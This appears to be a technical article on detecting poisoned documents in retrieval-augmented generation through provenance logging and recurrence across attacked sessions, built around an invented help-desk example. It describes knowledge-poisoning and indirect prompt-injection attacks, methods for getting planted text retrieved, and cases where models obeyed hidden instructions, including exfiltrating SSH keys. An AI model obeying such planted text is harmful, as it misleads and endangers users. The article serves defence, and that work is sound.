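# Detecting poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation by tracking provenance across attacked sessions

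## How a planted document attacks a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that the system retrieves from a collection of documents, called the corpus. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace it to a team at Facebook AI Research in 2020. RAG was meant to ease two weaknesses of language models, which lack information about events after their training and sometimes produce plausible but false answers. An organisation can change its assistant's answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model, but anyone else who gets a document into the corpus can change those answers too.

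One possible defence is to record which passages the system used in each session (one user's continuous exchange with the system), then look for documents that appear too often in attacked sessions. Published studies have measured parts of this defence, but not the whole. Whether it can work depends first on how a planted document causes harm.

### One question through the system

Brackwell is an invented company that sells home routers and runs a help desk chatbot on RAG. The chatbot's corpus has four sources, where a source is the party that supplied a document. Brackwell's staff write the manuals and the returns policy, a reseller sends in product pages, customers post on a public forum, and customers also supply much of the text in closed support tickets. A customer asks the chatbot whether she can return a router after opening the box. The returns policy allows this for 30 days.

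Before a user asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, often called chunks. Choosing their size involves a trade-off, according to Mu and colleagues, because long passages obscure their main point and short ones can split an idea. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

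When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p with vectors E(q) and E(p), it is

sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖),

which runs from −1 to 1. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores; five is a common choice in experiments. Many systems fetch a longer list at this point and let a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each passage in finer detail, pick the final few.

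For Brackwell's customer, the five passages might be a clause of the returns policy, two old tickets about refunds, a manual page on factory resets and a forum reply. The system pastes them into a prompt with the company's standing instructions and the customer's question, and the model answers, "Yes, within 30 days."

The prompt is vulnerable because the company's instructions, the retrieved text and the user's message all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, as Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. Nothing at run time separates the instructions the model should trust from the content it should only read.

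### The same question after someone plants a forum post

Suppose an attacker now replies to an old forum thread. The reply states that customers must get an authorisation code before they return an opened router, and it gives the attacker's phone number for getting one. The system splits and embeds this post like any other. Because the post is about returning opened routers, its vector lies close to that of the customer's question, and it takes one of the five places. The model combines the retrieved passages and tells the customer that they can return the router within 30 days but must call this number first.

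This is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false content so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. The post contains no commands, and a forum moderator would probably take it for a customer's honest mistake.

In another version, the post contains instructions, perhaps hidden from human readers, telling the model to disregard the policy and send the customer to a certain website. Placing instructions to a model in content it retrieves is called indirect prompt injection. If the chatbot can look up orders or send email, the instructions can target those functions as well as its answers. An attacker can also put a false fact and a command in the same post.

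An early demonstration shows why an attacker might want both. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers from a company's files. In their scenario, a saleswoman stores a forged sales report beside the genuine one on the shared drive, and the sales director asks Copilot about sales. Copilot reported both versions and linked to both documents, which would have made the director suspicious. The attack worked once the saleswoman added a line to the forged report saying that it took precedence over other documents. Copilot then left the genuine report out. Brackwell's policy clause is like the genuine report in that it competes with the false answer as long as it is among the five passages.

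In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the hostile instructions into the chat. In indirect injection, Ahmed and colleagues note, the user need not be the attacker, and the payload may have been in the corpus long before the question. Brackwell's customer is the victim of an indirect attack and may never find out. Both kinds produce attacked sessions, but when the user types the attack, the retrieved policy clause and two old tickets may be harmless even though they appear in the session's record.

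### Getting retrieved

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) described what they call the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets, chose a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. It was 97%, 99% and 91%, respectively, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model and an attacker who could neither inspect nor query the retriever.

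Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a planted text. The retriever must return it among its k passages, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Meeting only the first condition achieves little. When the planted text was only the target question, the retriever returned it every time on one question set, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

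The success rates of over 90% show that a handful of planted texts can be enough in a corpus of millions, but they are a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against a current system. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever fetched five, and on the smallest corpus 96% of the passages fetched for the target questions were planted. The true passages therefore had almost no chance to influence the answer, unlike the genuine sales report in the Copilot test. The models were also older, and the basic set-up had no reranker.

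Hidden instructions are harder to get retrieved. Most earlier tests of indirect injection put the hostile text directly in the prompt, or had the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a retrieval system would return such text. They used 11 standard corpora with 100 ordinary questions each, and planted one text per question. Injected instructions with no further preparation never reached the top five results on any corpus.

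A false fact about refunds is probably easier to retrieve than a command to the model because it resembles a question that a customer would ask. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, false passages with no added retrieval aid still took nearly half of the five places in the search results on one question set and almost all of them on another.

Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of each instruction, which an automated search had selected to bring the whole text closer to the target question. Retrieval rose to nearly 100% on most of the corpora and typically passed 80% on the two hardest. Competition from honest passages affected the results, while corpus size made no visible difference. A planted passage gets into the top five only if fewer than five honest passages score higher, so the researchers looked at the similarity of the fifth-best honest passage. On MS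 MARCO, a corpus of 8.8 million web passages, it averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. For Brackwell, this suggests that it is harder to get a planted passage retrieved for a question about returns, which a dozen good passages answer, than for one about an obscure firmware fault that no honest document covers.

They also tested the full attack, using real emails from the Enron corpus and ten questions that a mailbox owner might ask. With one planted email per question, a team of software agents running on GPT-4o sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines, in up to 80% of trials. A single agent on the same model did so in 2% to 4%. The attack requires the system to retrieve the planted email, but what happens afterwards varies greatly with the system's design.

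These tests covered only retrieval by embedding, without keyword search or a reranker. The attacker also has to tune the string to the embedding model that the system uses. A string tuned to a small Qwen model got the planted text retrieved only 10% of the time under OpenAI's model.

Two other studies cover some of the missing stages, though for different attacks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded 84% to 93% of the time against a bare retriever. When the pipeline also split documents into passages and reranked them, the success rate fell to between 12% and 17%. Splitting scattered the planted text over several passages, and the reranker ranked passages higher if they answered the question on their own. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for those stages, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. In *Semantic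 Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) added keyword search to vector search, and one optimised attack went from 38% success to none in 50 attempts. When attackers tuned their texts for both kinds of search, they succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

In both studies, the extra stage stopped attacks that were not designed to get past it, but it did much less against attacks that were. That alone makes a reranker or a keyword index worth having, since many attackers will not do the extra work. Even with one, Brackwell cannot assume that its corpus contains no planted documents.

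### Injections outside the laboratory

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further search services brought the total to roughly 15,400.

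Most of these cases look little like the attack on Brackwell. Site operators had placed about 80% of the Common Crawl cases on their own pages, and many were defenses meant to keep AI companies from reusing personal data or to expose automated visitors. The largest group was designed to spoil the model's output, for example by making it return random numbers. Only 13 cases in the whole collection were designed to extract secrets. Much of the text was copied, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Text that users had left in comments and similar places, the closest match to a hostile forum post, made up 220 cases on 81 hosts.

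About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of trials when the page came as plain text and in around 1% or less when it kept its markup, although some of those lower rates reflect pages too long for the model to process. The smaller models obeyed in 8% of the plain-text trials. A RAG system that strips web pages down to plain text before splitting them therefore gives its model the riskiest of the formats tested.

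The count is a lower bound because a phrase search misses injections in unusual wording or in languages other than English. It also cannot find knowledge poisoning, because a false statement contains no telltale command.

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email could get past Microsoft's classifier for such injections and make Copilot send data to an outsider. The victim did not have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. An attacker could steal anything in Copilot's context. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*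 rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

### A trace across sessions

An email to one employee threatens mainly that employee. A document in a shared corpus stays there until someone removes it, and it can reach every user whose question comes near it. On the web, at least, injections can last a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of their affected pages from a year earlier and found that 66% already carried an injection. (They started from pages that still had one in October 2025, so the figure favours the long-lived cases.)

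A Brackwell customer complains that she called the number and had her card details stolen. Her session used five passages, and nothing in it singles out the forum post, so the support team might well blame an ordinary model error. Over the next three weeks, eleven more customers complain. They worded their questions differently, and the system fetched different tickets and manual pages for them, but the same forum post appears in ten of the twelve sessions.

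The returns policy appears in all twelve attacked sessions, but it also appears in hundreds of sessions about returns in which nothing went wrong. The planted forum post appears in far fewer of those, because the retriever picks it only for questions about opened boxes. The defence tries to use this difference. It needs a record of which passages each answer used and where they came from, and a score for how much more often a document appears in attacked sessions than expected from its general use. A planted document that affects many users may then stand out in the combined record, even though no single session is enough to identify it.

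## Recording which passages each answer used and where they came from

Brackwell needs two kinds of record to notice that one forum post turned up in ten of twelve bad sessions. The system writes an admission record once, when a passage enters the corpus, describing the passage and the party that supplied it. It also adds an entry to a retrieval log for every answer, listing the passages behind that answer. Brackwell can't assume that its pipeline already keeps either record. Kapelinski and Kreutz point out in *RAGtrap* (2026) that a conventional pipeline stores a passage's text and embedding but may keep no verifiable link to its supplier.

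### An example of each record

Brackwell's admission record for the planted forum reply might look like this example, which uses invented values. Most of the fields follow the record format in *RAGtrap*; the parent document and version are additions to it.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Passage | forum-48213-r7-v1::c1 |
| Parent document | forum-48213-r7 |
| Version | 1 |
| Source | forum account netfix_88 |
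| Address | Brackwell forum, thread 48213, reply 7 |
| Content hash | SHA-256, 9c41e7… |
| Admitted | 14 September 2026, 02:10 UTC |
| Checks at admission | injection classifier: no finding |
| Signature | Ed25519, 5be0a2… |

The content hash is a short fingerprint of the passage's exact bytes. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so anyone can check whether the stored text has changed since the system admitted it. The signature allows the same check on the record itself.

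The retrieval log entry for the customer's question might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session and answer | S-90412, answer 1 |
| Time | 2 October 2026, 16:41 UTC |
| Question | Can I return a router after opening the box? |
| Passages given to the model, by rank | 1. returns-policy-v3::c4<br>2. forum-48213-r7-v1::c1<br>3. ticket-7719-v1::c2<br>4. ticket-8054-v1::c1<br>5. forum-30177-r2-v1::c1 |
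| Passages fetched but left out | 6. manual-bx4-v2::c31, and 14 more |
| Answer | Yes, within 30 days, but call this number first for a code |
| Actions | looked up order 55120 |
| Configuration | model, prompt template and corpus versions |

The passage identifier appears in both records and joins them. For a session s, let A(s) be the answers given in it, P(a) the passages that the model received for answer a, and doc(p) the parent document in the admission record of passage p. The documents used in the session are

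D(s) = { doc(p) : a ∈ A(s), p ∈ P(a) }.

Because D(s) is a set, each document counts once per session. Otherwise a customer who asked five follow-up questions about the same return would make the forum post look five times as suspicious. Using the source field instead of the parent document gives the set of sources used in the session.

The version matters because the attacker can edit the reply. If the attacker changes it to harmless advice after a week, the system should admit the new text under a new identifier, with its own hash. Kapelinski and Kreutz's design does this and retires the old identifiers, but it relies on the host platform to keep old versions. Brackwell should remove the old text from retrieval but keep it as long as any log entry refers to it. If Brackwell overwrites the text, an investigator who follows the log from a bad session will find a harmless post.

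### Capturing the log

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGLog, a tool that uses a pipeline's logs to identify which stage failed. It looks for ordinary faults and does not account for attackers. For each question, its log schema records the inputs and outputs of the embedder, the retriever, the reranker if there is one, and the generator, which is the model that writes the answer. The schema also has a place for a rewriter, an optional first stage that turns the user's question into a better search query.

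RAGLog gets this information without changes to the application's code. A proxy sits between the pipeline and the outside services it calls, and it stores the address, content, status and time of every request and response. Another copy of the proxy in front of the pipeline captures the user's question and the final answer, which mark the start and end of each run. RAGLog then assigns each call to a stage and groups the calls into one run per question.

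Two of the five open-source pipelines that Naveed and colleagues tested search their vector database inside their own process, so no retrieval call passes through the proxy. RAGLog instead reconstructs the retrieved list from what the reranker received. This is enough for finding faults, but a log built this way may contain a passage's text without its identifier, and the text may no longer match the stored copy. Brackwell would do better to log the identifiers from inside the retriever. It would also need to add a session number, because RAGLog treats each question as a separate unit.

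The tool's test results also show why logging only questions and answers would not be enough. Naveed and colleagues put 300 questions to each of the five pipelines, 1,500 runs in total, and had language models judge every stage. They found at least one faulty stage in 37% of the runs. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault before the generator. These faults occurred without any attack, so a help desk that saw only a wrong answer could not tell whether the retriever had missed the returns policy or had fetched a planted post.

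By the judges' labels, RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent working from the same logs with the same underlying model, found 46%, though 80% of its flags were correct. RAGLog costs about half a cent and takes about five seconds per run, which makes it cheap and fast enough to apply to every answer.

### Fetched, given to the model, or influential

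In those tests, the pipelines with a reranker could retrieve up to 64 passages for it to rank, and the generator received six of them. A log of only the retriever's output would list dozens of passages that never reached the generator. If Brackwell counted them all, each attacked session would make dozens of harmless documents look suspicious.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, distinguishes between using a passage and depending on it. A step *uses* a passage if the software supplied the passage to that step, so a passage that a filter removed beforehand does not count. A step *depends on* a passage if it would have behaved differently without it, so a step may use ten passages and depend on one. Software can log use directly, but establishing dependence takes an experiment, such as rerunning the step without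 the passage, however detailed the log is.

The recurrence method counts how often each passage is used. Counts from a single bad session would also implicate the returns policy and the old tickets, so the method compares many sessions. Finding which passage a particular answer depended on is a separate and more demanding task, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed with a tool called RAGForensics.

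Logging only the sources that the chatbot cites in its answer would be unreliable. Wang and colleagues class such citations as declarations by the model, the weakest kind of evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the model to cite the returns policy and leave out the forum post.

Passages that the system fetched but left out of the prompt are still worth logging, by identifier and rank, as long as the score ignores them. A planted post ranked seventh today may reach the prompt next month, when Brackwell changes its reranker or deletes an old ticket. The log would then show which earlier questions the post had nearly affected.

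Wang and colleagues advise designers who want to establish causes to prioritize being able to replay a run, and to log steps instead of tokens. The example includes a configuration field because, without the model version and prompt template, a rerun in December may behave differently from the October session for reasons unrelated to the forum post. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also want the log to include tool-call arguments, policy-check decisions, user approvals and safety-detector output. The tool arguments are essential when the attack works through hidden instructions, because the damage may be an email that the customer never sees.

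### Passage, document or source

The system can count how often passages, documents or sources recur. Whichever it counts, it should record the passages each answer used, because it can compute document counts from passage records but cannot recover the passages from document records. Natanzi and Tang likewise argue that provenance should survive when the system splits and embeds a text.

Passages are often too small a unit for counting. Rebuilding the index with a different passage length splits the same text at different points, and the new passages have no history. Documents are more stable, provided that Brackwell defines them sensibly. If a whole forum thread counts as one document, the attacker's reply shares a score with thirty honest ones, so it is better to treat each reply as a separate document.

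Counting bad sessions by source helps against an attacker who spreads an attack over many documents. In their PoisonedRAG attack, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question, and each text might appear in only two or three bad sessions. If the records show that all five came from the same party, their combined count would stand out.

That depends on what the source field contains. In *RAGtrap*'s sample record it is a web domain, so two pages on one compromised site share a source. At Brackwell, this rule would assign the attacker and every customer who has posted on the forum to the same source. The forum account is a better choice, although an attacker can open ten accounts. Recording both the account and the site adds almost no overhead and lets Brackwell count sources by either one.

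Wang and colleagues list storage, complexity and greater exposure of private data among the drawbacks of finer records. Storage is the smallest of these for admission records, which take 575 bytes each in *RAGtrap*, or 575 MB for a million passages, not counting embeddings and database indexes.

### Signed records and two indexes

Kapelinski and Kreutz's system shows what an operator can do with such records once it knows, or strongly suspects, that a source is hostile. They place a gate between the program that loads documents and the vector database. For each passage, the gate does the following:

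1. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the exact bytes, without tidying up spaces or punctuation first.
2. It runs whatever detectors the operator has installed and notes their verdicts. The prototype admits the passage regardless.
3. It writes the admission record and signs it with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check the record for alterations.
4. It stores the passage and the record, and adds the passage's identifier to two indexes. One is keyed by content hash and the other by source.

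To find who supplied a suspect text, the system hashes the text, looks up the hash in the content-hash index, checks the signature and returns the source. If the hash is missing, or if two sources supplied identical text, it returns no source. The source index lists everything else that the same party supplied. To revoke a source, the system deletes every passage on its list and refuses anything further from it. Neither operation calls a language model.

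A signature shows where a passage came from, not whether it is safe. If the attacker's post passes through the gate, it gets a valid signature. Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge this and describe their system as a recovery layer, not a detector, so somebody else has to find the suspect passage or source. They also assume an honest operator, since whoever holds the private key can sign anything. Even with an honest operator, the gate can sign only the information it receives. If the attacker had stolen an employee's login, the record would correctly name the employee's account but mislead readers about who wrote the post.

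The system has to recompute the passage's hash and compare it with the one in the record, because a genuine record attached to a different text would still pass the signature check.

### What the RAGtrap experiments measured

All three experiments use the PoisonedRAG texts and the Natural Questions corpus, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For the first experiment, Kapelinski and Kreutz took the top ten passages retrieved for each of 100 questions, giving them 500 poisoned and 500 clean suspect passages. They compared the lookup's speed with that of RAGForensics and a related method, RAGOrigin, which both use a language model to identify the responsible passages from the text.

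| Method | Time per suspect | Model calls for 1,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | 78.7 microseconds | 0 |
| RAGOrigin | 64.5 milliseconds | 2,000 |
| RAGForensics | 1.7 seconds | 1,000 |

The lookup was 819 times as fast as RAGOrigin and about 21,000 times as fast as RAGForensics, even though those two used a graphics card. But as Kapelinski and Kreutz acknowledge, the methods do different work. RAGOrigin and RAGForensics assess whether a passage is poisoned, without using records. The lookup only retrieves the name that the gate recorded, whether the passage is poisoned or clean. Brackwell could run the lookup on every passage in every flagged session, then use the slower methods only on the few that look suspicious.

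The same experiment tested content drift, which is any difference between the text an investigator holds and the bytes the system admitted. Kapelinski and Kreutz rewrote each poisoned suspect with a set probability and left the stored copies unchanged. The lookup never returned a wrong source, but the share of poisoned passages it traced to their source fell from 99% with no rewriting to 69% at a probability of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5.

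These figures follow almost directly from the number of rewritten passages, because every rewritten passage misses. They don't measure how often text changes in a real system, which depends on how the investigator obtained it. The lookup will fail if a Brackwell employee copies a sentence from a customer's screenshot, if a formatting step altered the passage after retrieval, or if the employee copies the post from the live forum and the page extracts slightly differently this time. Fetching the passage from the store by its logged identifier avoids all of these problems, and Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend that deployments log the identifiers for every answer. A passage that someone wrote into the database without going through the gate has no admission record.

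The missing 1% came from five poisoned passages whose exact text also appeared under a benign source. An attacker could arrange this by posting the same text from two accounts. A logged identifier helps here too, since it identifies the copy the system retrieved.

In their second experiment, Kapelinski and Kreutz compared two ways of removing planted passages. They built 206 documents that each mixed genuine passages with three planted ones. Deleting every document that contained a planted passage removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were genuine. Deleting passages by source removed only the 618 planted ones. When they varied the number of planted passages per document, whole-document deletion still removed the same 672 genuine passages, which made up 39% of the total removed with five planted passages per document and 77% with one.

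Deleting whole documents causes a real loss, as when a moderator removes a long thread because of one post. The perfect score for deletion by source deserves less weight. The datasets don't record who supplied each passage, so Kapelinski and Kreutz gave all the planted passages one attacker identity and the genuine passages benign identities, which made deletion by source almost certain to work. On Brackwell's forum, the attacker might use several accounts, or take over the account of a customer who has posted good advice for years.

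The source index also made removal faster. In a corpus of 4.4 million passages, finding and deleting 100 took 43 microseconds with the index and 208 milliseconds by scanning the whole corpus in memory. Few operators would notice a fifth of a second during a clean-up, so sparing genuine passages matters far more than the speed. The timings also exclude updating a real vector database and clearing its caches.

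The third experiment tested whether the planted passages did harm. Kapelinski and Kreutz gave the top five passages for each question to a small Qwen model, and it produced the attacker's answer for 98 of the 100 questions. Zou and colleagues got a similar result on this corpus with a different model.

### Protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it

The signatures in *RAGtrap* cover the admission records, but nothing comparable protects the retrieval log. Wang and colleagues surveyed tracing systems and found none whose published description established protection against later tampering. Whoever runs such a system could edit, delete or reorder log entries. That is tolerable while Brackwell is debugging its own chatbot, but it is a weakness if a reseller disputes the removal of its product pages or if the person who planted a document also has access to the log.

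The log also contains whatever customers typed, which at a help desk includes names, order numbers and complaints. Natanzi and Tang call for collecting as little as possible, restricting access, redacting sensitive text and setting retention limits, but they don't say how long to keep the data. A short retention period makes detection harder because a planted document can go unretrieved for a long time until someone asks the question it targets. On the web, most of the injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues traced back had already carried an injection a year earlier. Computing the score also requires a history of ordinary sessions to compare with the attacked ones.

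A sensible compromise is to keep some fields longer than others. The recurrence score uses only the session number, the time, the passage identifiers and whether anyone flagged the session. Brackwell might keep those for a year and delete questions and answers after 60 days, except in flagged sessions that are still under investigation. However, a reviewer who finds a planted document in the fifth month could then see which sessions used it but could no longer read or replay most of them.

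Deleting the questions does not make the log anonymous. Someone who sees a list of passages about late payments can tell roughly what the customer asked. Natanzi and Tang list hashes of prompts among their useful log fields. These would let Brackwell spot repeated questions without storing them, but anyone could recover a common question by hashing likely guesses. Brackwell also has a good reason to keep some link to the customer, because if the forum post turns out to be malicious, the company will want to warn everyone who received that phone number. It could store the table that matches session numbers to customers separately and open it only for that purpose.

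## Deciding which sessions count as attacked

The retrieval log lists the documents that each session used, but not which sessions an attacker affected. Brackwell has to get that label from elsewhere, such as a classifier, a rule about forbidden actions, a customer's complaint or a reviewer. All of these sources miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. The flagged sessions, which have been labelled as attacked, may therefore differ from the attacked sessions, in which an attack took place.

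### Two error rates

The miss rate, m, is the share of attacked sessions that get no flag. The false-flag rate, f, is the share of sessions without an attack that get one anyway:

m = P(not flagged | attacked)
f = P(flagged | not attacked)

Papers on detectors usually report recall, which equals 1 − m, and the false-positive rate, which corresponds to f. They often count false positives per message or per passage, but Brackwell needs the rate per session, which is higher because a session contains many passages. If a session uses 15 passages and a classifier wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless passages, 9% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false positive, assuming the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared injection detectors on harmless outputs from AI agents' tools. In one set of tests, the widely used detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of these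 outputs, enough to stop 69% of the agents' tasks.

Attacks are rare, so even a small f can fill the flagged set with harmless sessions. If π is the proportion of attacked sessions among all sessions, the proportion among flagged sessions is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

Say Brackwell has 20,000 sessions in a month, including 40 attacked ones. If the label misses 25% of attacked sessions (m) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (f), it flags 30 attacked sessions and about 200 harmless ones, so only 13% of the flagged sessions contain an attack. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise that to 60%.

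A single accuracy figure hides all this. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant, fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), so a detector that never flagged anything would be over 99% accurate at identifying those successes. Attack success rate is no substitute. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that it mixes the detector's performance with the model's own resistance and leaves out harmless traffic.

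The false-flag rate can also drift after the operator sets it. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that wrongly quarantined 0.5% of clean pages in their calibration data. The same threshold wrongly quarantined 0.59% to 0.65% of clean pages in the test data. This drift is small, but much larger ones occur when the type of text changes.

### Classifiers that read the user's message

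A classifier that checks what users type gives the wrong label for this purpose, although it is easy to obtain. If a user tells the chatbot to ignore its rules and refund a router they never bought, the classifier correctly flags the session, even though none of the documents the system fetched is poisoned. It misses the session where the customer receives the attacker's phone number, because that customer typed an ordinary question about an opened box.

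In an indirect attack, the system is serving what *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls "a benign user", so the user's message contains nothing for a classifier to find. Rai (2026) tested this in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, using a detector that normally reads the question and the retrieved text together. It caught 99.4% of the attacks in a test set of 659 records, but none when he blanked out the retrieved text.

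If Brackwell counted sessions flagged only for the user's message, documents would look suspicious merely because hostile users ask about the same subjects. It should store these flags as a separate label and treat them as false flags in the recurrence count. The exception is a session in which an attacker asks the chatbot a question to check whether a planted post is working, since that session contains the post.

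Message classifiers also vary in how well they classify messages. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on held-out prompts from those collections and on three new test sets. No detector was best on every test set. On a set where the harmless prompts deliberately contained suspicious words, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best overall score, ahead of much larger neural networks.

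The table shows the share of attacks that DeBERTa, one of those networks, caught when the threshold allowed 1%, 5% or 10% false alarms. The last column is for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner that Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain.

| Test set | DeBERTa, 1% | DeBERTa, 5% | DeBERTa, 10% | LLM Guard, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
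| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| Larger standard injection set | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

The training set was small, and some results were unstable. DeBERTa's 60% on the suspicious-words set is an average over three training samples, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. The results in the table are also better than an operator should expect, because Akinrele and Gowda found the thresholds for 1%, 5% and 10% from the test data, while an operator has to choose a threshold before the attacks arrive. Brackwell therefore has to measure m and f on its own traffic instead of taking them from a vendor's benchmark.

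### Classifiers that read the retrieved text

Running the classifier on the retrieved passages checks the text that contains the attack. Rai's detector, a language model with half a billion parameters, had a false-positive rate of 2.6%. On the same test set, ProtectAI's classifier caught 89% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7%, and Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 90% but flagged 69% of the harmless records.

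Technical documents are hard for these tools because they are full of commands. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but hostile in a news article. Rai built 120 pairs, each with the same sentence in a harmless and a hostile setting. His detector labelled both versions correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's. A large language model generated both the training and the test records, so the results may be worse on real manuals.

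*Passing the Test You Trained On* shows that a detector's false-alarm rate can vary widely with the type of text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 67% of the structured tool outputs in one benchmark. Format also affects how many injections detectors miss. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), converting web pages to Markdown cut recall by 14 to 16 percentage points for subtler injections, such as those that try to change the model's role, but by only four points for blunt ones that tell the model to ignore previous instructions.

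False facts are a bigger gap. Rai ran his detector on 300 planted passages from PoisonedRAG, and it flagged only two, because it looks for instructions and the passages contain none. Brackwell's forum post, with its invented authorisation code, would probably get through for the same reason.

A detector can instead check whether documents contradict each other. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines that check with four others, including a search for unusual embeddings. By design, it cannot catch an edit that changes a value but leaves the wording intact, such as changing "30 days" to "13 days" in a copied policy.

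Even a good text classifier, when used to label sessions, tends to repeat its mistakes on the same document. If it wrongly flags a manual page on factory resets, it flags every session that used the page, and the page then looks just like a planted document. Collecting more sessions won't correct this. Labels based on something other than the documents, such as complaints or forbidden actions, provide more independent evidence.

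### Signals from inside the model

An operator that runs its own model can also examine the model's computations. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model writes the next one. They found that a poisoned document draws a disproportionate share. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention that the answer pays to each retrieved document and divides by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K that sum to 1 and computes their entropy:

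H = −Σ w_k log w_k.

With five documents and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 1.61 if attention is even and 0.78 if one document gets 80% and the other four get 5% each. A linear classifier combines H with other measures of how attention spreads over documents and tokens.

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They retrieved five Wikipedia documents per question and, for the poisoned version, replaced two with PoisonedRAG texts. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. D-SCAN's AUC on the three sets was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 when the model generated ten answers per question, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 when it generated one.

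Unlike the instruction detectors, D-SCAN works on false facts. It also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, though less well than successful ones. Detecting failed attacks matters because they still put the planted document in the session's record. Ren and colleagues also found that the model was more confident in its poisoned answers than in its clean ones, so a detector that flags low-confidence answers would miss the poisoned ones.

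D-SCAN performs only modestly better than simpler methods. Asking a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether the context was poisoned gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.79 and 0.85, which are 0.01 to 0.03 below D-SCAN with a single answer. The test questions may also favor D-SCAN. When there is no attack and the answer draws on several documents, the model's attention spreads across them. But Brackwell's customers often ask questions that one clause of the returns policy settles, so attention might concentrate on the policy even without an attack.

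Other internal signals target hidden instructions, and they do not all measure the same thing. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five of them on two open-weight models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. They separated attacks that the model obeyed from attacks that it did not. On a Qwen model, two of the methods had the same overall AUC of 0.79 but opposite strengths:

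- PIShield, a classifier trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, scored 0.90 on failed attacks and 0.64 on successful ones.
- Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction, scored 0.69 on failed attacks and 0.95 on successful ones.

Each method showed the same tendency on the second model, Gemma. A plausible reason is that a blatant injection is easy to detect and also easy for the model to refuse. But a model that can detect an injection may still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 flagged the injection when asked to look for one, yet followed it during a task, on 20% of pages.

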